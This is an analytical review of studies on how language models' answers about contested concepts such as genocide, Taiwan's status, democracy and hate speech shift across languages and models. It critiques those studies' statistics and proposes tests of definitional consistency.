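The word "genocide" looks easy to translate into the many languages that borrowed Lemkin's term, but some languages built their own word from native parts. The legal definition under the Genocide Convention should be the same in Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Article X makes the texts in those five languages equally authentic, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a treaty's terms mean the same in each authentic text.

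| Language | Official term | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|
| French | génocide | Lemkin's coinage, from the Greek for race or tribe and the Latin for killing |
| German | Völkermord | Murder of a people |
| Chinese (UN text) | 灭绝种族 | Exterminating a race or ethnic group |
| Chinese (Taiwan's 1953 statute) | 殘害人群 | Cruelly harming groups of people |

A German speaker who went by the parts of the German word for genocide would expect it to mean killing, although Germany's statute also covers taking a group's children away. A Chinese speaker who did the same might not expect the UN's Chinese term to cover a religious group. People don't normally work out a word's meaning from its parts, so these are only possible sources of difference.

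National law can matter more. Article 211-1 of the French criminal code protects the four groups listed in the Genocide Convention and also any group defined by "any other arbitrary criterion", though it requires a concerted plan. A regime that carried out a plan to wipe out a banned party could therefore commit genocide under the French code but not under the Convention. A model asked in French for the legal definition of genocide may reasonably give the one in the French code, and its answer would then differ from the English one without being biased.

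The other two changes are harder to tell apart. Suppose a model answers "Is Taiwan a country?" with "yes" in English and "no" in Chinese. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Some lawyers think recognition by other states matters too. The model may have applied a different test in each language, which is a change of concept, or applied the same test but taken a different side in the dispute. It may also have recalled different facts in each language.

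### Territory

Early work in this area dealt with disputed territory. In *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty*, Castillo Eslava, Mougan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 who had rights over Crimea, the West Bank and Transnistria. It leaned towards Ukraine and Palestine, as the UN and Wikipedia do, but stayed neutral on Transnistria, which the UN and Wikipedia treat as part of Moldova. The study did not compare languages. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) report in *Clash of Languages* that Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024) did, and found that models' multiple-choice answers about such disputes changed between languages.

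*LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) asked chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian whether the conflict in eastern Ukraine was a civil war. This comes closer to testing a concept, because the answer depends on how much foreign involvement a "civil war" can include. But it also depends on the model's account of Russia's involvement, so a different answer in Russian wouldn't show whether the definition or that account had changed.

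In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and avoided listed phrases such as "province of China". Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the pass criteria are close to Taiwan's official position, so the benchmark measures stance. It can also penalise accurate reporting, because under the rule as written an answer fails even if it only attributes "province of China" to Beijing.

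Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models got different results in Chinese and English, but the published scores show a difference for only 12. The other five got the same verdict on every question in both languages. Two of them passed all ten questions, two failed all ten, and Llama 3.3 70B passed nine. For 11 of the 12 models that differed, the gap was one or two questions. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, each passed eight questions in Chinese and ten in English.

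DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko calls this statistically significant (p = 0.046), but that figure comes from an approximate test that is unreliable when only four verdicts differ. All four differed in the same direction, so the exact version of the test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Ko suggests that Chinese developers deliberately tuned their models' English answers to influence foreign readers, but the evidence for this is thin. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 also did worse in English, though by only one question each, and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 did better in English by one.

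Comparing the two ways of writing Chinese gives better evidence that a model's answer can change while the words stay the same. Converting a sentence from Traditional to Simplified characters, the script of mainland China, keeps every word. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that when a researcher named Hsiao made this conversion, commercial models' answers moved towards Beijing's position. It also cites a result in which Kimi K3 passed all ten of a Taiwan benchmark's first-stage questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified.

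Translation can't explain that result. Kimi may treat the script as a clue to where the user lives, or Simplified characters may make it draw more on what mainland authors have written. Most likely its stance changes, though the scores don't rule out a change in its criteria for statehood.

### Inventors, national history and atrocities

The language of a question also affects which facts a model mentions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something. The questions were either open ("Who invented the radio?") or gave two names to choose from, and the models produced about 76,000 answers. They were more likely to name a claimant when asked in the language of the country that celebrates him.

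| Claimant | Language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (movable type) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Reis (telephone) | German | 65% | 51% |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

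Across all the claimants, asking in a claimant's own language raised the odds of a mention by about 80%. The language made little difference for the famous English-speaking inventors because the models nearly always named them anyway. Magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants all share English as their language, served as a control and showed little or no language effect.

Only 4.6% of the answers gave one name as settled fact and left out every rival, so most users would have learned that a dispute existed. The Russian and English answers usually differed in whom they included, without flatly contradicting each other.

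Some of these disputes are partly about what a word means. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 from a launching rail, while Santos-Dumont's machine took off on its own wheels in 1906, which his admirers argue a true aeroplane must do. A model that names him more often in Portuguese may have learned this stricter definition, or it may only have been trained on more text about him. Guey and colleagues recorded which names the models gave but not why, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

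Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, had 13 models judge 14 disputed statements in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. In every language, nearly all the answers held the Antonescu regime responsible for the Holocaust's crimes in Romania. Answers about national stories varied more by language. In Hungarian, agreement with the overall majority fell to 0.38, which would correspond to five of the 13 models, on whether Transylvania was "predominantly Romanian" in 1918. In Russian, it fell to 0.15, or about two models, on whether the dictator Ceauşescu's early contributions to welfare were "irrefutable".

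Both statements contain a word that a translator could easily make stronger or weaker. In the Hungarian census of 1910, Romanians made up a little over half of Transylvania's population. Two people who accept that figure could still disagree about whether Transylvania was "predominantly" Romanian, depending on what they take the word to mean.

The models were also inconsistent within a single language. When Cocu and colleagues ran the yes-or-no questions four times, the answers matched in all four runs only 75% of the time in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. This implies that some of the disagreement between languages is random variation.

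*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) tested chatbots on a subject close to genocide. It put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the answers with the work of historians. The best combinations, such as Bard in English, were fully accurate about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian were fully accurate about 30% of the time or less. The tests were run in September 2023, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

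Moral language varied even more. Bard added moralising statements to over 80% of its English answers about particular atrocities against Poles, and about a quarter as often in Russian. Bing Chat moralised in more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians and in none of its English ones. A reader could mistake these differences for a judgment about which massacres were worse. Makhortykh and colleagues asked each question only once per language, and some groups of questions were small, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

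### Language compared with choice of model

These studies show that language can affect the answer, but not how much it matters compared with other factors. Amayuelas and colleagues tried to measure this using 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, including democracy, immigration and renewable energy. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten under neutral instructions.

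The researchers converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content. They fitted a simple statistical classifier to separate the model's passages in favour from those against, and used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two. The average position is the "neutral point" for that model, language and topic. If a model's neutral writing about democracy sits halfway between the two sides in English but close to the favourable side in Thai, its neutral point differs between the two languages.

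Terms involving language explained 62% of the systematic variance in the neutral point, topic alone explained 26%, and terms involving the model explained 12%. By this measure, switching from English to Thai matters more than switching from one company's model to another's. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language leaned the same way on every topic. Language shifted the neutral point most on democracy.

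But the systematic part is only 12% of the total variance. The other 88% came from differences among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, each from a differently worded prompt. Language therefore accounts for about 7.4% of the total (0.62 × 12%) and the model for about 1.4%. A single answer is very weak evidence of a model's usual position in any language.

The translations may also explain some of the difference between languages. The prompts were short phrases that Claude had translated from English only once. Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, more than half the 0.284 units from changing the language. Changing the model moved it by 0.085. The 11 models shared much of the same pattern across languages, but they were all given the same translations, so a slightly slanted phrase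 in Thai would have affected all of them.

The neutral point can also move even if the neutral writing stays the same. Each scale runs between the model's own arguments for and against a concept, so if its argument against democracy is milder in Thai, the neutral Thai passages will seem closer to that argument. These results also don't show how a model defines "democracy". A model could define it identically in all 16 languages and still write about it more warmly in some.

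### Stable answers

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and told them to answer only yes or no. Swiss officials write these texts for voters in each language, so the translations are unusually good. "Same answer" below is the share of referendums on which a model's answers in the four languages agreed, leaving out refusals.

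| Model | Yes in German | Yes in Italian | Yes in French | Yes in Romansh | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 51% | 52% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 10% | 17% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 56% | 60% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 40% | 50% | 54% | 77.1% |
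| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 94% | 54% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 38% | 19% | 82% | 50.0% |

Grok's 83.3% is high partly because Grok rejected nearly everything. A model that voted at random, but with Grok's rate of yes votes in each language, would cast the same vote across languages on about 61% of the referendums, compared with about 13% at GPT-5.4's rates.

GPT-5.4's 97.9% could come from remembering the referendum results in its training data, which would let it give the same answer in every language without weighing the proposals. In German, its votes also matched the real results of 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler checked the models with known release dates and found no significant drop on referendums held after their release, but there were few such referendums.

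Mistral approved 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language that some 60,000 people speak regularly. It also refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as noes would lower the 82% to about 48%. The models' shifts between languages did not match the real voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, though a test with 48 votes could have missed a moderate link. Mistral apparently wasn't imitating the voters who speak each language, and it may handle some of the languages badly.

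Other evidence of stability comes from the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) reports results for five models that each took it in English, Spanish and French. All 15 results were on the economic left, and all but one, from the old GPT-3.5 in French, were libertarian.

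Comparisons between individual models were much less stable. The five models form ten pairs, and on each scale four or five of those pairs swapped order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some had been nearly tied in English. The answer to whether these models lean left was the same in all three languages, but the answer to which leans furthest left may depend on the language.

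Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to testing concepts in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They had eight open models take the questionnaire in 14 languages while playing political roles, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian. Changing the language often moved the results by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the roles usually stayed in the same order. To play a role, a model has to connect the role's description with opinions on particular issues, so the stable order suggests that the larger models interpret "left" or "libertarian" in a broadly similar way in each language. The test is too coarse to detect a difference as fine as whether the definition of genocide includes political groups.

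### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between studies comes from what each one averaged. A position on the Political Compass sums up dozens of answers, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that five statements produced 57% of all the movement on the economic scale between English and Spanish. Users usually ask one question, and a model's answer to it can reverse between languages even if its overall position stays the same.

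The effect of language also depends on the topic. Models' answers about Ceauşescu and Popov varied a lot with the language of the question, while their answers about the Holocaust in Romania and the Wright brothers varied little. Answers seem most likely to differ where one language community tells its own version of a story and most others ignore it. Amayuelas and colleagues expected topics that involve values to be more sensitive to language than technical ones, but found no reliable difference.

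Studies of a few Western European languages may miss larger differences in other languages. In their work on English party manifestos, Weeber and colleagues found little difference among five Western European languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested a wider sample of 14 languages in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* and found that Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often departed from the general pattern. But a language's size or distance from English doesn't reliably predict how much answers shift. Debevc and colleagues saw shifts in French and German comparable to those in Slovenian and Persian, and in the Swiss study Italian disrupted Llama's answers the most.

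Forcing a model to answer yes or no can exaggerate or understate the effect of language. If a model is 51% likely to say yes in German and 49% likely in French, recording only its more likely answer turns a trivial difference into a reversal. A model may also answer yes in both languages but give quite different reasons, which a one-word answer hides. The Romanian study found that models' ratings from 1 to 10 were often inconsistent with their yes-or-no answers in the same language.

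Poor translation could make answers shift between languages. To test this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with independent machine translations, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few particular statements, 12 remained. Six others became clear only with the new translations, and one changed direction. Translation therefore explains some individual results but not the overall pattern, at least for three closely related languages.

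Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven open models and found that the larger ones gave more left-wing and libertarian answers in most languages, which brought their answers in different languages closer together. Yet in the large version of Aya Expanse, 53 of 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social scale, compared with 28 in the small version. This could happen if the larger model answers more consistently when the researchers reword the prompt, because a smaller gap between languages would then be statistically significant. Size doesn't guarantee stability, since the Swiss study used only leading models and still found scores from 50% to 98%. The amount of training a model had in each language probably matters too, but developers rarely publish that.

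### Wikipedia as a possible source

Wikipedia's language editions are separate encyclopedias with their own editors, and developers commonly train models on them. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, compared how 20 editions describe 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English, extracted who did what to whom, and scored the verbs. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, Jack gets a higher power score than Alice.

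When speakers of the language had fought in the war, the Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions described their own side as having more power and initiative than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions described theirs as having less. Much of this followed the results of the battles. Across the 20 languages, the share of battles won had a correlation of 0.95 with the gap in how powerful the two sides were described to be, so an edition that describes its own side as weak may just be reporting defeats. Some differences between languages remained after the researchers accounted for who won.

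When a language community had stayed out of a war, its edition's account was much the same as those in other uninvolved editions, with similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.9. Xia and Gomez-Zara conclude that involvement is an important source of divergence. But they used different methods for the two kinds of war, so the results don't show exactly how much more the involved editions disagree.

This resembles what models do with Popov and Transylvania, but no study here shows that they learned their national stories from Wikipedia. Xia and Gomez-Zara tested no models. Guey and colleagues checked whether the length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in each language explained their results, and it explained very little. However, length is a crude measure that doesn't capture how the article presents the story.

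A researcher could test this directly by training two copies of a small model on the same data, except that one would get the Russian Wikipedia's war articles and the other Russian translations of the English ones. If the copies then answered Russian questions about those wars differently, the articles would be the cause. For chatbots that search the web, a researcher could run a similar test without training a model, by asking the same question twice in Russian, once with the Russian article supplied and once with a translation of the English one.

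### A test of definitions

The Genocide Convention would suit a test of whether definitions change with the language, because its five authentic texts spare the researcher from having to translate the definition. In each of the five languages, the researcher would ask a model to do four things:

1. explain what "genocide" means, with no mention of law;
2. state the definition in the Genocide Convention;
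3. decide whether a set of invented cases meets that definition, such as the siege, the stolen children and the banned party;
4. say whether other governments should impose sanctions on the state responsible.

Researchers could score the first two answers against a checklist of the Convention's elements. The cases should use invented countries, since real names would introduce the same problems as the country swaps. They should also name the Convention, because otherwise a model that applied the French code to the banned party might be wrongly marked as failing. The pattern of changes would then help show where the difference lies.

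| What changes with the language | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the general explanation | The word has a different ordinary meaning, or the model has a different national law in mind |
| The definition in the Convention | The model knows the treaty less well in one of the languages |
| The verdicts on the cases, but not the definition | The model applies a different concept from the one it states |
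| Only the view on sanctions | The model's stance has changed |

The researcher would need two independent translations of each case to separate the effect of language from that of wording. The quantity to report is

language effect = (share of verdicts that differ between two languages) − (share that differ between two translations into the same language).

Suppose 18% of a model's verdicts differ between English and Russian, and 12% differ between two Russian translations. Subtracting the 12% leaves a language effect of 6 percentage points, so reporting the full 18% would make the effect look three times as large. Repeating each question several times would show how much of the 12% is due to randomness.

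Varying the language of the answer separately from that of the question would also help. In the study of inventors, the models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so Guey and colleagues could not tell whether reading Russian or writing it made Popov more prominent in the answers. Asking in Russian for an answer in English, and in English for an answer in Russian, would separate the two effects. If the classification depended on the language of the answer, a user could get a different classification of the same massacre just by asking the model to reply in English.

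## What happens when a model gives one meaning to a word that has several?

A model could mislead people by always choosing one of a word's legitimate meanings without mentioning the others, even if it treated every country alike and gave the same answer in every language. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this ambiguity collapse. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, they argue that it could change how people reason about contested words and, in time, what the words mean. The argument is plausible, but some of the studies they cite don't support it.

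An Iowa law banned school library books that depict "sex acts", and in 2023 a school district there used ChatGPT to screen its books. Some passages in the Bible might or might not count as depicting sex acts, and a plain yes or no hides that somebody had to decide whether they do.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" to include vagueness but exclude words like "bank", whose meaning is usually clear from context. They accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of nine harms, which they sort into three levels.

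- Process: people stop working out contested words for themselves and lose the skill, while the power to settle meanings moves from publicly accountable officials to companies.
- Output: the answer leaves out other meanings and borderline cases, or presents a value judgment as a fact.
- Ecosystem: one reading hardens into the default, different models converge on it, or groups use the same word in different senses without noticing. People may also become less able to tolerate uncertainty.

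People and institutions settle meanings all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models are a particular worry because they are cheap to use and always available, so a single habit affects an enormous number of questions. They add that people may take a friend's answer as something to think about but a model's polished answer as final. Institutions, for their part, usually settle meanings through procedures that leave a record, identify who is responsible and allow an appeal.

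The contrast with judges is convincing. Anyone who reads about the November ruling on Myanmar can learn that six of the fifteen judges disagreed, and why. Dictionaries are a closer comparison, since they are also cheap and nobody can appeal against their definitions, but a dictionary usually prints several senses together, so readers can see there is a choice. The claim that people treat a model's answer as final is less certain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hedge it with "perhaps", and a user can ask a chatbot what else a word might mean and get a reply in seconds.

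### The risks for legal and political words

Someone who asks a model what "democracy" means may learn only that it is a system in which citizens choose their leaders in free elections. That answer omits Gallie's other two conceptions, equal access to office and continuous participation. The omission matters in practice because a country can do well on one conception and badly on another.

When a model uses one definition without saying so, its answer can contain a value judgment that is hard to notice. Suppose a user asks whether the bombing of a police checkpoint was terrorism, and the model replies that it wasn't, because the victims were police. That conclusion follows from one definition and not from others, but the reply reads like a fact about the bombing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling". Legal words are especially prone to it, since "the legal definition"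 sounds neutral even where several statutes define the word differently.

Lock-in happens when an early choice becomes hard to reverse. It can happen when a research team uses a model to label a million attacks as "terrorism" or "not terrorism", because later researchers may treat the labels as data and later models may learn from them. Courts face this problem too, because precedent binds later judges, but unlike the research team, they have established ways of managing it, such as deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to decide it yet.

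People were adopting fixed definitions long before language models existed. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* collected 493 definitions of hate speech from more than 100 cultures, taken from dictionaries, research, Wikipedia, legal texts and online platforms. The definitions varied a good deal, but many fields had borrowed definitions from one another without considering the culture that would use them.

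When one model gives a contested word a single meaning, others might make the problem worse by giving it the same one, because a few companies build most models and many products share the same underlying model. A shared, precise reading could also break up agreements that depend on vagueness. Diplomats often leave a clause open so that states with opposed interests can sign it, and several governments adopted the 1974 Definition of Aggression while attaching their own interpretations. If every delegation's software had supplied the same precise reading, some governments might have refused to agree. Losing such an agreement isn't always bad, because one that means different things to each party can fail when somebody needs it.

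### How narrow are models' descriptions of democracy?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that models offer only a few generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech", while rarer but reasonable interpretations effectively disappear. They cite *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a large and careful study that doesn't show that this happens.

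Wright and colleagues gave 27 models 200 writing requests, adapted from real ones, on each of 155 topics. The topics included general concepts, historical events and public figures from 12 countries. A model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and the researchers put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. They measured the diversity of the groups with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

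D = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. The result is roughly the number of different claims a model makes, with rare ones counting for less. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. One that makes the same claim 97% of the time and three others 1% each scores only about 1.2.

GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with an average diversity score of 2,621, but the pages from a simple Google search scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was too small to capture the web's full variety. Diversity had risen since 2023 in three of the four model families. Giving the models search results raised their diversity by about 70% on average. Large models were less diverse than small ones.

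None of this measures definitions, because an essay on democracy can make many different claims, about ancient Athens, Swiss referendums and falling turnout, while using one concept throughout. Wright and colleagues use "democracy" and "free speech" only as illustrations, in charts of the ten most common claims about each topic across all the models. The tenth claim appears half as often as the first, which is quite a gentle drop, although they call it rapid. Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies, the tenth item would appear only a tenth as often as the first. Wright and colleagues also didn't check whether any particular conception of democracy was missing.

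Their evidence on uniformity is better. For five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia, and the reverse never happened. All the responses were in English, so this doesn't show what a model would write in the local language.

A more direct test would be to ask a model many times what democracy is and count the legitimate conceptions it mentions. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on other subjects. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, leading models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list.

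Kirsten and colleagues measure coverage, the share of all valid answers that the model gives. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, but people dispute which conceptions of democracy are valid. Suppose a researcher lists five conceptions, including the one-party "people's democracy" of communist states, and the model mentions two of the other four. Its coverage is 40%. A researcher who thinks one-party rule is not democracy would list only the other four, and the same answers would score 50%.

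### Hate speech across models

There is much better evidence that models apply different working definitions of hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used templates to generate more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Most had the form "All [group] are [insult]" or "Some [group] are [insult]", and many added a call to exclude or harm the group. Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1. Fasching and Lelkes gave the systems no definition of hate speech, to see which one each would apply by itself.

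The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective tool to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool. For insults aimed at "woke people", it ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 for Mistral's. These gaps are hard to interpret because the systems don't share a scale. OpenAI's tool seems to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629, so a sentence scoring 0.5 would be flagged as hate speech by OpenAI's tool but not by Mistral's.

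When a sentence praised members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's tool scored it above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored it about 0.03. For sentences that praised people while calling them by a racial slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. These gaps are too large to be explained by a difference of scale. The systems seem to differ on whether mentioning a hateful group or using a slur is enough to make a sentence hate speech, or whether the sentence must also express hostility. Either rule is defensible, and a platform might want to ban praise for the Klan, but it would need to know which rule a tool follows.

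The systems agreed more about the concept's central cases. They gave high scores to attacks based on sexual orientation (0.822 on average) and race (0.786), and lower, more varied scores to attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500). Scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary, which may explain some of the difference in agreement.

Fasching and Lelkes show that the systems disagree, but not which is right. The researchers are now comparing the scores with people's perceptions and with American legal definitions of unprotected speech, according to Annenberg, their school at the University of Pennsylvania.

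*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) identifies 14 elements in 20 definitions. Three of them, a message, a target and hostile content, together describe offensive language. It becomes hate speech when a fourth is present, which is that the attack concerns characteristics members of a group supposedly share. For example, calling a neighbour an idiot is offensive, but it becomes hate speech if the reason given is his religion.

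Melis and colleagues then gave three small models either no definition or one of several definitions built from these elements. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences, Llama 3 8B did best with no definition, with an F1 score of 0.848, compared with 0.767 when given the definition that HateCheck's creators used. Flan-T5 improved from 0.722 to 0.760 with that same definition. Mistral 7B scored 0.786 both with no definition and with the definition of offensive language. Melis and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral's own concept of hate speech is close to offensive language.

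That is weak evidence. Mistral scored almost the same, 0.782, with the basic definition of hate speech, and even identical scores can come from quite different labels. A model with such a broad concept of hate speech should also flag too much text, but Mistral more often missed hate speech than wrongly flagged other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that models have different implicit definitions. Fasching and Lelkes's study supports that claim, but Melis and colleagues' study barely does.

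Xiong's bachelor's thesis, *Which definition of hate speech* (2026), tested Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on separate criteria for hate speech as well as the overall label. Both models labelled hateful content accurately and were good at identifying the group under attack, but they misapplied a criterion about dominance to nearly all hostile speech. A model can therefore get the labels right while misapplying part of the definition, and an accuracy score wouldn't reveal the error.

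### Uniform meanings, inconsistent labels

Models can give a word the same meaning and still disagree about which cases it covers. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that different models often reach different verdicts on the same content, and infers that they have no "single, stable notion of hate speech", but the different verdicts alone don't establish this.

If a word has three legitimate meanings, A, B and C, and ten models all use A, the models can still disagree about how to apply it. For example, 80 of 100 cases might be clear under A and 20 borderline, with each model in effect tossing a coin for the borderline ones. Any two models would then agree on about 90 cases. No user of any model would hear about B or C, even though the disagreement on the other ten cases would look like healthy diversity.

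The opposite can happen too, since two models with different definitions of terrorism would still agree about most attacks.

Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models to reduce the differences in how they treat particular groups. A majority vote would even out arbitrary differences between the models, but it would leave the meaning they share in place. It would also make that meaning look better supported, because the agreement of ten models could be mistaken for ten considered judgments.

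### Rival meanings on request

If a model leaves out a meaning, a user may still be able to get it by asking. Kirsten and colleagues measured what models leave out separately from what they can give when asked, and found that asking for alternatives recovered some, but far from all, of the missing variety.

Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested whether models can work with rival conceptions of justice. They invented a world of thinking geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can more easily join the ruling council, and no shape chooses its number of angles. They asked seven models from late 2024 what would make this world just according to John Rawls, who allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and according to Robert Nozick, who accepted any inequality that arises without violating anyone's rights.

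| | Recalled the theory | Applied it to the shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | 7 of 7 | 5, and 1 partly |
| Nozick | 4, and 1 partly | 4 |

QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, gave the best answers. It reached different conclusions about the same facts under two theories, and each conclusion fit its theory. Under Rawls's theory, it suggested that the council's advantages might be acceptable if its members used their position to improve the lives of shapes with more angles. Under Nozick's, it concluded that unequal membership could be just if nobody's rights had been violated.

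Two small models failed when asked about Nozick. Qwen 2.5 7B attributed "justice as fairness" and the difference principle to him, but both are Rawls's ideas. This is worse than leaving Nozick out, because the user believes she has heard the other side. Asghari and Biały suspect that models do better on Rawls because more people have written about him. If so, the conceptions a model is least likely to mention may also be the ones it explains worst when asked.

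Asghari and Biały graded the answers themselves, sometimes generously. Llama 3.1 8B got full marks for applying Rawls even though it assumed that shapes with few angles were disadvantaged. Current models would probably do much better. But the prompts named the philosophers, and users who have never heard of Nozick won't know to ask for his view.

### Do people adopt the model's reading?

Ambiguity collapse matters much more if a model's choice of meaning influences people. The evidence suggests that it does, at least when the model supplies a label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara in which annotators on subjective tasks tended to accept the labels a model suggested, which changed the overall distribution of labels.

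The model also looked more accurate when the researchers judged it against labels that it had helped to produce. Suppose people working unaided would agree with a model on 60% of cases, but would adopt its label in half of the remaining cases if they saw it. Showing them the labels would raise agreement to 80% without improving the model. A team relying on such labels could conclude that the model's reading of a contested word was the common one.

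Annotators can accept a label at work without adopting the concept behind it. Those paid per item have a good reason to click "agree" and move on. In an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote about social media with a slanted writing assistant moved towards its opinion in a survey afterwards. But the opinion was about whether social media is good for society, and people could change their minds about that without changing how they defined anything.

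No one seems to have tested whether a person who gets one definition of terrorism from a chatbot goes on to use it. In a fairly easy experiment, one group would read a single definition written by a model, another would read two rival definitions, and a third would read none. A week later, everyone would classify a few attacks without help, including the bombing of the police checkpoint. If only the group with the single definition had moved towards it, that would support both the worry about collapse and the remedy of offering alternatives.

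### When one answer is better

Users often need a single answer, and sometimes only one is correct. The Genocide Convention, for example, doesn't protect political parties. The reply "some say it does, others disagree" would misrepresent a dispute about what the treaty should cover as a dispute about what it does cover. This is consistent with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument, which concerns only terms that have several legitimate interpretations. Kirsten and colleagues also grant that a standard answer is often the useful one.

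Questions are harder to handle when the competing readings have unequal support. If a model lists every reading of "imminent attack" that a government has put forward, it places the claim that imminence can include 47 years of hostile conduct beside the *Caroline* formula, as though lawyers were evenly split. Listing readings without weighing them would also reward governments for inventing new ones. A good list shows who accepts each reading, which for the "unwilling or unable" doctrine means naming states on both sides.

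This also requires the model to judge which questions are settled. Courts and treaties help with legal terms, but "democracy" has no equivalent authority, and calling one conception of it standard means taking part in the argument over its meaning.

### Comparing the remedies

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest training models to ask clarifying questions, showing several interpretations side by side, and sending borderline cases to people. Which one makes sense depends on why a question has more than one answer.

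| Question | Source of the difficulty | Most useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Genocide Convention protect political parties? | None | No, though everyday use of "genocide" is wider |
| What is the legal definition of terrorism? | Statutes differ | Ask which country, or name the statute used |
| Is this country a democracy? | The concept is contested | The verdict under each main conception |
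| Is this a large enough "part" of the group for genocide? | The border is vague | Say that it is borderline, and what would tip it |

Asking which sense the user means works well for the terrorism question, because most people know which country they care about, but it works badly for democracy. Someone who doesn't know the rival conceptions of democracy can't choose between them, and would learn more from seeing how the verdict changes with each one. Asking also adds an exchange each time, which may irritate users who only want a quick explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to existing datasets of ambiguous questions that developers could use for training, but the questions in AmbigQA, for example, are mostly factual and become easy to answer once the user says what they meant.

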